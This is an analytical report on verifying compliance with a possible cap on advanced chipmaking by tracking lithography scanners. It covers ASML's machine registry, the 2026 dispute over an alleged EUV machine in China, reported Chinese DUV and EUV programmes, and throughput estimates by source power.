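# Detecting Undeclared, Domestically Built Chip Lithography Machines

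## What a registry of ASML machines records and what it misses

A lithography scanner projects a circuit pattern from a plate called a mask onto a silicon wafer. Chipmakers repeat this step for each of the dozens of layers in a modern processor, and the finest detail a scanner can print limits how small the transistors and wires can be. The Dutch company ASML makes all the commercial scanners that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and most of the other advanced ones. Governments that want to limit production of advanced chips, especially chips for artificial intelligence, have therefore tried to control who gets scanners. The Netherlands has blocked sales of ASML's best machines to China since 2019.

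An international agreement to cap advanced chipmaking could also oblige every state to report the scanners on its territory. The obvious way to cheat would be to run an undeclared scanner, meaning a working scanner that the state was required to report but did not. A registry that lists known scanners with their owner, location and status would help catch some of these, but it would not include a scanner that a state's own engineers had built in secret.

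### How a scanner prints a chip

A chip factory, or fab, first coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist. Inside the scanner, light picks up the pattern from the mask, and the optics shrink that pattern, normally fourfold, and focus it on the resist. The scanner lights only a narrow strip at a time, so it sweeps the mask and the wafer past the light in opposite directions until it has covered a rectangle the size of a large chip, then moves to the next one. This sweep gives the scanner its name. A developer then washes away part of the resist, and other machines etch the pattern into the material underneath.

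A short formula gives the finest lines that a single exposure can print:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a machine can print in one exposure is k₁λ/NA. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ is a factor for the rest of the process that cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV lithography uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and puts a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, above the limit of 1 for a lens in air. This gives a minimum half-pitch of about 36 nanometres, and fabs reach about 38. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres. Its standard machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33, so the minimum is about 10 nanometres, and fabs reach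 about 13. The wavelength is fourteen times shorter than in DUV, but the lines are only about three times finer because EUV optics gather a much narrower cone of light.

Fabs without EUV can still make finer lines by multiple patterning, which splits one dense layer into several exposures or process steps. Engineers can divide the pattern between two masks and print the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first. Or they can print one set of lines, grow a thin film on the sides of each line and remove the original line, which leaves two in its place. Every extra step takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. Industry insiders put the yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, at only about 40% for advanced chips made this way, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. If a layer takes three DUV exposures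 instead of one EUV exposure, and half as many chips work, the fab needs six times as many exposures on that layer for each working chip.

An EUV scanner is very different from its DUV predecessor because nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass. It therefore operates in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The light source fires a laser at tens of thousands of tiny droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a hot plasma that emits light at 13.5 nanometres. Each mirror has dozens of thin molybdenum and silicon layers, and even a good one reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it. After eleven reflections, a typical number between the source and the wafer, about 2% of the light remains, so the source has to be very powerful. The mask is also a mirror, with an absorbing pattern on top. The wafer stage, the moving table under the optics, has to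 align each exposure with the earlier layers to within a nanometre or two while accelerating hard in both directions.

### Why a cap would count scanners

An inspector can count lithography scanners far more easily than the AI chips made with them. Scanners are few, the size of a bus, in need of constant maintenance and built by very few companies, while the chips are small and number in the millions. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told the investment trust Scottish Mortgage (2026) that without EUV there would be no three-nanometre or two-nanometre node, or generation of chipmaking process. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) quotes FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calling DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". FDD Action is not neutral, since it has endorsed a bill to restrict DUV machines, but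 its reasoning holds up reasonably well given how much easier scanners are to count.

The count has to include immersion DUV machines. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* recounts that the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei have used multiple patterning to make logic chips below the seven-nanometre class, and a registry of EUV machines alone would miss that production. The count would also have to include DUV scanners from Nikon and Canon, ASML's Japanese rivals. Even a full count gives only a ceiling on output. ASML (2025) pointed out in a written reply to the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur that a fab also needs machines from several other suppliers to make chips.

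Each entry should record at least the machine's serial number, model, owner, building and status, such as crated, in production, idle or retired. Owner and building need separate fields because a company can own a machine it has never received. SMIC, for example, bought an EUV scanner from ASML, but the Dutch government stopped the delivery in 2019 and the machine has never left the Netherlands. The entry should also include dated records of moves and service visits and, for a retired machine, where its main modules (the light source, optics and stages) went.

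ASML already keeps something close to this for its EUV machines, and in 2026 it had to use it.

### The dispute of June 2026

In a series of meetings, including one in April 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's senior leadership he was concerned that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. Bloomberg broke the story in June. ASML denied it the same week, saying that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor "any component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China after report of US concern*).

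ASML had by then prepared a presentation titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China" and circulated it in Washington. Bloomberg saw the presentation, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* reports the figures of 314 EUV systems in operation and 26 retired, none of them in China. According to TechSpot's account of the Bloomberg story, ASML also wrote that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet and that customers cannot move a machine without its help.

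Physical facts support the claim about moving the machines. An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in the holds of several large cargo planes. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026), which reports that parts of the industry ridiculed Lutnick's concern, explains that the scanner then needs long installation, calibration and service. ASML's *Our business strategy* profiles a support engineer in Arizona whose job is to keep customers' EUV machines running. A thief would have to move the machine and then run it without that support.

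American officials offered much less in public. Several senior members of the administration told Bloomberg anonymously that they had evidence of ASML shipping EUV-related components and special transport equipment to Chinese customers. They would not show it, citing its sensitivity, and did not say they had proof that an EUV machine was in China. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had such proof. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) notes that Washington had aired suspicions about EUV reaching China before, also without evidence.

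Little has come out since. In July The Economist reported that ASML had repeatedly asked for evidence and received none, and that people briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had gone to China. Some believed that related components could have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties, and others suspected that the real grievance was ASML's lawful trade in DUV machines. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told the magazine on 2 July that his government was not investigating. *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), an internal Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs note dated 3 July, describes the Bloomberg article as sharing rumours. By the autumn the argument in Washington had moved to DUV sales and servicing.

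The two sides may be contradicting each other less than it seems. ASML's denial covers only equipment that ASML itself shipped and that was "specially designed" for EUV. A lifting frame or a pump that serves both kinds of machine could fall outside that denial and still look like EUV equipment to an American official. So could a part that a supplier sold directly. This is a guess, and ASML has also flatly denied shipping anything EUV-specific. The registry lists 340 whole machines, so it cannot settle a dispute about parts.

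ASML's record is strong on whole machines. Nobody can search all of China for an EUV scanner, but ASML can show that each of the 340 it has made is somewhere else. The record is weaker for the 26 retired machines, which no longer send data to ASML or get visits from its engineers. Fouquet told Loizos (2026), in *The US says ASML’s top chip tool may be in China*, that every machine ASML has shipped is either in use with a monitored customer or has been dismantled and returned to the company. The assurance for those 26 therefore depends on ASML's custody of the parts. The whole record also comes from a company with a great deal to lose, so an outside inspector would want to check it against customers' own books and see some of the machines.

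### Diverted, rebuilt, domestic, hidden

"Is there an undeclared scanner in China?" lumps together four situations, and a registry is worth a different amount in each.

A diverted machine is one that ASML built and that someone moved to a place where it should not be. A registry is best at detecting this kind of machine, because a serial number is left without a machine, the data stop, and the engineers have nothing to visit. For EUV, the dispute suggests that a diversion would be hard to hide for long. DUV machines are tracked much more loosely. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese fabs hold at least 340 of them (the match with ASML's EUV total is a coincidence), more than double the number at the end of 2023, and IO+ puts the figure at more than 300. Outsiders have to estimate the number, which suggests that DUV is far from having a registry. Most of these machines are in China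 lawfully, so one could be diverted by truck from a permitted fab to a forbidden one without crossing a border.

A rebuilt machine is one that engineers assemble around ASML parts, which can be spares, modules from scrapped scanners, or the parts of a working scanner they have taken apart. According to Tom's Hardware, this is impossible for EUV because the machine has 100,000 components. (An interviewer for Scottish Mortgage put the number at more than 700,000, presumably counting components differently.) That seems right for a machine made only of spares, but it is less convincing if the builder makes most of the machine and needs ASML parts only for the pieces they cannot make. Experts who worry about third-party suppliers ought to have this kind of mixed machine in mind. A registry of whole scanners would not reveal such a machine. A registry that tracked the main modules might, though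 no list could track every valve.

Someone trying to rebuild a scanner has a better start with DUV, because China already has DUV machines to take apart. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would bar ASML from selling DUV machines to Chinese chipmakers and from servicing those already there. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran cited by Hindustan Times, expects that if servicing ended, the machines would probably go to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese scanner maker, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and mine their data. Supporters of the bill can answer that China will copy what it can in any case. But ending service would make a registry less useful. Today, a Chinese DUV scanner would stand out if its owner stopped asking for parts and engineers. If ASML had to stop servicing all of them at once, a lack of requests would no longer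 set any one machine apart.

A registry of ASML machines would show no missing serial number or module if China built its own scanner, because that scanner was never on the list. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, which had not yet made working chips. Responding to such reports in an interview reproduced by AIChief, Fouquet said that reverse-engineering a machine requires having one first, and that China has no EUV machine. That is a fair point about copying, but it applies less to people who already know how the technology works, and a registry does not track their knowledge. ASML keeps its China-based staff away from EUV technology, but it cannot control where former employees work, and a US court found in 2018 that a competitor set up by former staff had stolen its secrets.

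ASML's clean count therefore tells an analyst almost nothing about whether China has built a scanner of its own. The term for this is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if an undeclared scanner exists than if none does. All 340 ASML machines would be where they should be whether or not a domestic one was running in Shenzhen, so for that question the ratio is one, and the evidence should move nobody. The count is useful in another way. Suppose that an analyst finds a chip in China that only EUV could have made, and at first thinks a diverted machine and a domestic one equally likely. Suppose also that a diverted machine would escape ASML's count one time in twenty. A clean count then makes the domestic machine twenty times more likely than the diverted one. (The one in twenty is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it.)

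An agreement could add domestic scanners to the registry too, but entries for Chinese-made scanners would depend on what China chose to report, whereas entries for ASML machines come from a seller outside China.

A hidden machine is a domestic scanner inside a fab that the state has already declared. It is the hardest of the four to find, because the declared scanners also need the building, electricity, chemicals and engineers. An inspector could try comparing the fab's output with what its declared scanners can do. Suppose, in round numbers, that a fab has ten immersion scanners, each capable of 4,000 exposures a day, and its process needs 40 immersion exposures per wafer. The fab can finish 1,000 wafers a day, and an undeclared eleventh scanner would raise that to 1,100. But engineers who trimmed the process to 36 exposures would reach 1,111 with the ten declared scanners, so the inspector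 would need to know the recipe to within a few per cent to tell the two cases apart. In a fab with a single declared scanner, a second would double the output, which would be much harder to explain away. Counting finished chips instead of wafers makes detection harder, because uncertainty over whether the yield is 40% or 80% could conceal several hidden machines.

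## China's own immersion DUV and EUV machines: what has been reported

Most public information about China's own advanced scanners comes from a handful of news stories that cite anonymous sources. The companies rarely comment, and other outlets often retell the stories with small changes, so it helps to know which outlet first reported each claim and how many sources it had. The evidence is better for immersion DUV, where Chinese fabs have been testing machines since 2025, than for EUV, where it mostly concerns one prototype that had made no chips by the end of 2025.

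### Immersion DUV machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest scanner maker, has a mixed record on announcements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026), SMEE built a prototype 193 nm machine in 2011 but never achieved steady sales. In late 2023 a shareholder claimed that SMEE had developed a machine for 28-nanometre chips, a generation that leading fabs introduced around 2011, but the claim was retracted. SMEE now reportedly has an immersion machine of that class in the final stage of customer validation, but TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) takes this from a post on East Money, a Chinese finance site. In November 2026 SMEE exhibited a model of a dry machine in Shanghai, which has no water under the lens and uses longer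 wavelengths. The state newspaper Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* repeats SMEE's claim that such machines have processed more than 10 million wafers. Even if that is right, dry machines of this kind cannot make advanced AI chips.

The better-documented immersion machine comes from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC had begun testing it. According to a summary of the story in *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025), the machine is meant for 28-nanometre chips, could reach the seven-nanometre class with multiple patterning, and has mostly Chinese parts. TrendForce reports that the newspaper's sources thought it could in theory reach five nanometres, with much lower yields. A year later the Financial Times found that SMIC and Huawei were still testing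 it, on simpler chips than the AI chips its makers intend it for, while SMIC used ASML machines for production. Two stories a year apart make it fairly credible that the machine exists and works to some degree.

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* cited two people who said that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion DUV machines. The story did not name the company, but said it planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027 for SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. A day later a Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, cited one unnamed source who identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned firm set up in August 2023 with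 seven billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital. The source said that Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and that its machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. The two stories give some independent support to the claim that production had begun, but not to the production figures, which Reuters took from The Information.

Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna was already delivering its first five machines. The company may have met its full-year target by July, but it looks more likely that a plan was reported as fact. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian summary of The Information's story, mentions that delays at local suppliers were holding back production in 2026.

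In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026. This conflicts with The Information's figure of five, and no one has publicly explained the difference. The target may have gone up. There may also be two production lines, since the Financial Times describes Yuliangsheng as a spin-out of the toolmaker SiCarrier that builds its own machine, while Reuters' source said its teams were inside Aishengna. TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* (2026) notes that no one has confirmed either version on the record. Or the counts may cover different things. Accounts of the September story mention 12 "DUV machines" and several prototypes in development, so the 12 might include machines that The Information's sources would have left out.

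These explanations give different totals for 2026. Two separate lines could mean 17 machines, one line with a higher target means 12, and one line with an inflated or mistaken target might mean five or fewer. Averaging the two reported figures would give eight or nine, which no source reported. An analyst should record both figures with their dates and company names, and treat them as plans until a named fab confirms a delivery.

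China's output is small by any of these counts. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines worldwide in 2026. Chinese chipmakers imported about 90 of ASML's NXT:1980i machines alone in 2024 and 89 in 2025, according to a US think tank's estimate in *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026). The Chinese machines are also not equivalent to ASML's. After the July reports, JP Morgan analysts cautioned that making a handful of immersion tools is different from making tools fit for high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers.

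In August, a columnist for the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips went further, calling it highly unlikely that a complete unknown could bring a production-worthy immersion scanner to market. After its first immersion prototypes, ASML still needed years to eliminate defects, some of them caused by air bubbles in the water over the fast-moving wafer. That is a good reason to doubt that Aishengna's machines are ready for production, but a weaker reason to doubt that they exist, because the firm, though little known, has absorbed two existing lithography teams. The columnist also concedes that ASML's patents are public and that others can learn from them.

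Machines described as domestic may also contain foreign parts. The Financial Times' sources said Yuliangsheng uses lenses from the German firm Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

### Huawei as coordinator

Huawei, the telecoms and chip-design company, reportedly has a coordinating role in both the DUV and EUV efforts. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei was playing "a project management role in China's DUV push". He said a prototype achieves little unless thousands of suppliers and customers act together, and somebody has to organise them. Huawei invests in makers of lenses and light sources through its venture arm, Habo, and helps toolmakers get their machines into fabs, including SMIC's. Reuters' sources said the government runs the EUV project and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes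 with thousands of engineers.

Huawei's formal ties to SiCarrier are less clear. Huawei denies any affiliation, but the Financial Times has reported close technical and business links. According to American Affairs, a US policy journal, other Chinese chip firms are wary of Huawei's growing dominance, and SMIC is under pressure to push its ASML machines beyond their intended limits to make Huawei's designs. A search for an undeclared scanner could reasonably start with Huawei's suppliers and investments, but it could miss a separate effort if it stopped there.

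### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

The main evidence for the Shenzhen prototype, which former ASML engineers built, is Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), published in December 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that the engineers had completed it in a high-security laboratory in early 2025. The machine could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. (TrendForce later moved its assembly to late 2025, apparently confusing the date of the machine with the date of the story.)

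The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor. The builders first tried to match the dimensions of ASML's machines, failed, and then made theirs many times larger to get more power. That size might be tolerable in a laboratory, but it is far from practical for a fab that needs dozens of machines. The builders rely partly on components from older ASML machines. The optics are the weakest part, because the researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, a state laboratory, made the machine operational by feeding the EUV light into its optical system, but one of Reuters' sources said the optics still needed significant refinement.

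The government aims to produce working chips with the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Both dates are for working chips, not for volume production at a tolerable cost. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that progress would be meaningful once the light source had enough power, ran reliably and did not contaminate the machine too much. The Reuters report gives no figures for power, reliability or contamination.

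There may be a second EUV project. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that SiCarrier, also in Shenzhen, was leading an early-stage effort codenamed "Mount Everest". Reuters did not mention SiCarrier, and the two outlets may have been describing the same work.

In early 2026, SMIC co-founder Wang Yangyuan, executives from three other chip firms and several professors published an article in the journal Science and Technology Review. According to a press report that user nl copied to the SemiWiki forum, they claimed "breakthroughs" in EUV lasers, wafer stages and optics but treated integrating them as a separate task. This is consistent with a project that has the main subsystems in some form but has not yet made them work together as a scanner.

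### Three ways to make the light

Chinese groups are studying three methods of generating light at 13.5 nanometres. The first, used in ASML's machines, is to heat droplets of tin with a laser. One pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger one heats it to around 200,000 degrees Celsius. A curved mirror collects the light and focuses it on a point at the entrance to the optics, where engineers normally measure its power. Tin debris settles on the mirror, so hydrogen must flow over it to keep it clean. Reuters did not say how the Shenzhen prototype makes its light, but a team of ASML veterans with ASML parts would presumably choose this method.

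Smaller firms are also developing EUV light sources. In November 2026 EUVIC Optics raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million) to develop a source with solid-state lasers instead of the usual carbon dioxide lasers, a mirror made of many segments, and wider droplet nozzles that should clog less. *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reports its chief executive's claim that the prototype is already good enough for finding defects in chips and developing resists. Both uses need far less light than printing wafers in volume, so such a claim is not evidence of a scanner. The start-up Langdao Silex advertises just over 15 watts, apparently measured at the plasma before any mirror collects the light. The first machines of ASML's NXE:3400 series delivered 125 to 150 watts after collection, and Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes even that as far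 from enough for volume production.

The second method uses electricity for most of the laser's work. A weak laser vaporises some tin between two electrodes, and a powerful discharge heats the vapour into plasma. Supporters argue that this needs a simpler machine and wastes less energy. In March 2025 reports spread that Huawei was testing such a system at its site in Dongguan. TrendForce relays a version with trial production in the second quarter of 2025, while DIGITIMES's *China's EUV breakthrough* gives the third quarter and traces the claim to two technology websites, XFastest and Wccftech. In both versions, full production would start in 2026. Tom's Hardware found that no primary source had ever confirmed any of this, so the reports are almost no evidence of a working scanner. ASML's demonstration machines were already using discharge sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and the company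 later settled on lasers because it could get more power from them.

The third method produces light from electrons in a storage ring instead of from tin. The electrons circle at close to the speed of light and emit radiation whenever magnets bend their path. Normally they emit out of step with each other, so N electrons give about N times the power of one. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to use a laser to squeeze the electrons into bunches shorter than the wavelength of the light they emit, so that the electrons in a bunch emit in step and the power grows with N squared. The ring would have to be 100 to 150 metres around, and the idea remains an academic project. Hutcheson (2025), in *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, considers such rings very useful for research but impractical for manufacturing.

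### How long the rest will take

Sceptics mostly accept that the prototypes exist but doubt how much they matter. In October 2026, after Langdao Silex unveiled its light source, Jo (2026) quoted two South Korean professors in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggested that China was partly trying to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions were futile. He said a Chinese 193 nm machine had caused excitement a few years ago but, as far as he knew, had never reached mass production. He added that the South Korean firm Esol could also claim to have built an EUV source and printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for commercial chipmaking. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results.

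This is a good reason to discount what companies unveil at trade fairs. It applies less well to the Shenzhen prototype, whose builders reportedly worked under false names, or to Aishengna, which has no website. A government can leak a secret on purpose, but a leak meant to impress Washington would probably not have mentioned that the prototype had not produced working chips.

Analysts at the bank UBS, led by Francois-Xavier Bouvignies, wrote in September 2026 that China seemed to be where ASML was in 2004. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* applies this to EUV in its headline but to lithography tools in general in its text. Lianhe Zaobao's *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术* makes clear that the comparison is with ASML 15 years before it mass-produced EUV machines. At ASML's pace, China would mass-produce them around 2041, and UBS expects no viable Chinese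 alternative within a decade.

The comparison rests on patents, especially for light sources and lasers, and it could be wrong in either direction. A secret programme has good reason not to file patents, so China could be further along than they suggest. It could also be further behind, because the patents reveal least about the optics, which Reuters' sources found to be the prototype's weakest part. China also already knows that commercial EUV is possible, as Koch pointed out, whereas ASML had to find that out.

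UBS expects China to make immersion DUV machines in high volume in two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by a group that forecasts AI development, gives a median date of 2035 for a commercially viable Chinese scanner capable of seven-nanometre chips, with a range from 2032 to 2038. The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones, since a factory can produce many scanners before any of them makes seven-nanometre chips economically. The AI Futures Project forecast also relies on the history of ASML alone, which has 98.7% of the immersion market, and one company's history is limited evidence for a six-year range.

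The four dates are less contradictory than they look because they refer to different milestones. The dates 2028 and 2030 are for working chips from an EUV prototype, 2035 is for a commercial DUV machine, and 2041 is an extrapolation from ASML's path to mass-produced EUV. The earlier dates would matter for an agreement that counted any working scanner.

### Other countries

Companies and researchers in Japan, Russia and the United States are also developing lithography technology. Japan's Nikon sold 11 immersion scanners in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next, but plans to deliver a prototype of a new immersion model to a major chipmaker by 2027. Canon sells a machine that stamps patterns into resist instead of projecting them. Russia is much further behind. In 2025 a centre in Zelenograd announced a machine for 350-nanometre chips, a technology from the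 mid-1990s, while physicists in Nizhny Novgorod have proposed a longer-term programme using light of 11.2 nanometres. In the United States, the start-up xLight is developing a particle accelerator as a light source for EUV scanners, and Substrate wants to print with X-rays. A rule that defined scanners by the wavelengths ASML uses would not cover Canon's stamping machine, the Russian 11.2-nanometre proposal or Substrate's X-ray machine.

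## Deciding what to look for: research machines, production machines and how many would matter

A rule against undeclared lithography machines would cover university laboratories that publish their results if it applied to every machine that prints with EUV light, but a secret programme could run for years without breaking it if it applied only to ASML-class production scanners. Choosing a target between these requires knowing what a lithography programme looks like as it grows and how many AI chips its machines could make at each stage.

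### From a bench to a fleet

A programme usually starts with a light source on a laboratory bench. At this stage, an outsider can measure little except the source's power and how long it runs without stopping. According to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, Langdao Silex's 15-watt source uses a 1,000-watt laser and can reportedly run for over 100 hours, while commercial use requires roughly 500 watts. Small sources also have legitimate research uses. *Fundamental Understanding of Exposure and Process Chemistry for Enhanced Lithography and Stability* (2025) describes how researchers at imec, a Belgian chip research centre, study the chemistry of resist by exposing samples to light from an electric-discharge source. They sweep a spot of light about five millimetres wide over a sample the size of a postage stamp, without printing a pattern.

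A small-field exposure tool adds a mask and a few mirrors, so it can print real patterns, but only on a tiny part of the wafer. In 2004 researchers at the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron in Berkeley, printed 30-nanometre lines with a two-mirror tool. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, gives the field of such a tool as 0.6 by 0.2 millimetres. A production scanner's field is 26 by 33 millimetres, about 7,000 times larger. Fine lines are therefore a poor sign of a programme's progress. The Berkeley tool printed finer lines than an immersion scanner can in a single exposure, but it could never have made a processor.

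A full-field prototype needs mask and wafer stages that move in step and, in ASML's design, ten mirrors, four to shape the light and six to project the image. It can still be far too slow for production. Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es report in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* that the first EUV prototype, in 2006, took more than 21 hours to expose one wafer. The Shenzhen machine is probably at about this stage.

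The next stage is a pilot machine in a fab, where process engineers learn to use it. ASML's pilot machine, the NXE:3100, had a source of about 10 watts, the figure used in *Nanometer resolution mask lithography with matter waves* (2018). Bakshi, an EUV consultant, put the output of EUV scanners at 10 wafers an hour in 2012. According to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, output was a little over 10 wafers an hour in 2014 and reached 170 to 175 by 2019.

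A production fleet differs from a pilot machine mainly in steadiness. In the slides *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), ASML reports that a machine exposed more than 3,000 wafers in a day for the first time in February 2022. That year, 51 machines each exposed more than half a million wafers, which none had done in 2018 or 2019. Patterns printed by different NXE:3600D machines also align to within 1.1 nanometres, so a fab can start a wafer on one machine and finish it on another.

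| Stage | Power entering the optics | Field | Alignment error | Wafers a day | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench source | Up to tens of watts | None | None | None | Hours to days |
| Small-field tool | Under a watt can do | Under 1 mm² | Rarely matters | A few samples | Hours |
| Full-field prototype | Up to about 10 W | 26 × 33 mm | Several nanometres or worse | 1 to 100 | Long stops |
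| Pilot machine | 10 to 100 W | 26 × 33 mm | A few nanometres | 100 to 1,000 | Perhaps half the time |
| Production machine | Above about 125 W | 26 × 33 mm | 1.5 nm or less | 1,000 to 3,000 | 70% or more |

The boundaries are judgements based mostly on ASML's machines. The 125-watt figure comes from *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026), which dates EUV's commercial viability to 2018, when reliable light sources passed that level.

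Mask and resist consumption rises with these numbers. A prototype can run on a handful of test masks and a few bottles of resist. A process with 20 EUV layers needs at least 20 masks for every chip design, plus replacements. At a couple of millilitres of resist per wafer, a machine that exposes 1,400 wafers a day uses about three litres daily.

### How fast a given machine would run

Source power is the number that reports of Chinese progress most often give, and a short calculation turns it into wafers. Suppose the scanner spends t seconds on each wafer doing everything except exposing it, such as loading it, measuring it and moving from one field to the next. The resist needs a dose of D joules per square centimetre over an exposed area A, so each wafer needs A·D joules. If the source gives P watts and a fraction f of the light reaches the wafer, then the exposure takes A·D/(f·P) seconds.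 An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

wafers per hour = 3600 / (t + A·D / (f·P))

The constants come from published specifications. ASML rates its NXE:3400B on 96 fields of 26 by 33 millimetres, which makes A about 824 square centimetres (more than the area of the wafer, because fields at the rim extend past the edge). For the later NXE:3400C, ASML specifies 170 wafers an hour at 20 millijoules per square centimetre and 135 at 30, or 21.2 and 26.7 seconds a wafer. The extra 10 millijoules add 5.5 seconds, so the first 20 must take 11, which leaves 10.2 seconds for t. A dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre over area A is 16.5 joules, and delivering that in 11 seconds takes 1.5 watts at the wafer. With a 250-watt source, f is 0.6%.

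An independent figure makes this tiny fraction believable. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by ASML engineers, gives 50 watts at the mask for a 250-watt source. The mask and six projection mirrors, each reflecting 65% of the light, would cut that to about 2.5 watts. The rest of the gap could come from light fired as the beam runs past the edge of each field, and from power held back to keep the dose steady. Older machines lost more of their light. Bakshi's 2012 worked example implies an f of 0.3%, as do the figures Fomenkov and colleagues give for the power needed at the source and at the wafer.

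At a dose of 30 millijoules, with t at 10.2 seconds and f at 0.6%, the formula gives:

| Source power | Exposure time per wafer | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 W | 275 seconds | 13 |
| 100 W | 41 seconds | 70 |
| 250 W | 16 seconds | 135 |
| 500 W | 8 seconds | 195 |

The 250-watt row doesn't test the formula, because the formula already uses ASML's figure for that machine. Later models provide better tests, using the round power levels in ASML's slides. At 350 watts the formula gives 164 wafers an hour, and ASML specifies 160 for the NXE:3600D. Its successor, the NXE:3800E, has faster wafer stages, as van Gerven explains. If those cut t to 8.1 seconds, the formula gives 196 wafers an hour at 400 watts and 220 at 500. Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond* gives 195 on delivery and 220 after an upgrade. Because 8.1 seconds was chosen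 to fit the 220, only the 195 tests the formula for this model.

Fifteen watts at the entrance to the optics would give roughly the speed of ASML's pilot machines of 2012 to 2014. But Langdao Silex's 15-watt figure is apparently for light at the plasma, and Bakshi estimated in 2012 that only about 10% of that light could be collected. The optics would then receive 1.5 watts, and the machine would expose little more than one wafer an hour. Modern collecting mirrors do better. Doubling the power from 250 to 500 watts increases wafer output by only 44%, because handling time starts to dominate. Above a few hundred watts, news of a faster wafer stage matters about as much as news of a brighter source.

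### From wafers to AI processors

An EUV machine processes fewer wafers an hour when making real chips than when exposing ASML's standard wafer. Hosler, in *Laser-produced plasma source productivity*, modelled EUV machines for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and assumed that product wafers need 40 millijoules and 127 smaller fields, against 20 millijoules and 96 fields for the standard wafer. Those conditions cut the 250-watt machine's output from 135 wafers an hour to about 92. Hosler also assumed that the scanner and the equipment around it would be available 73% of the time and busy for 90% of that, or 66% of the year. The machine would then make about 530,000 wafer exposures a year.

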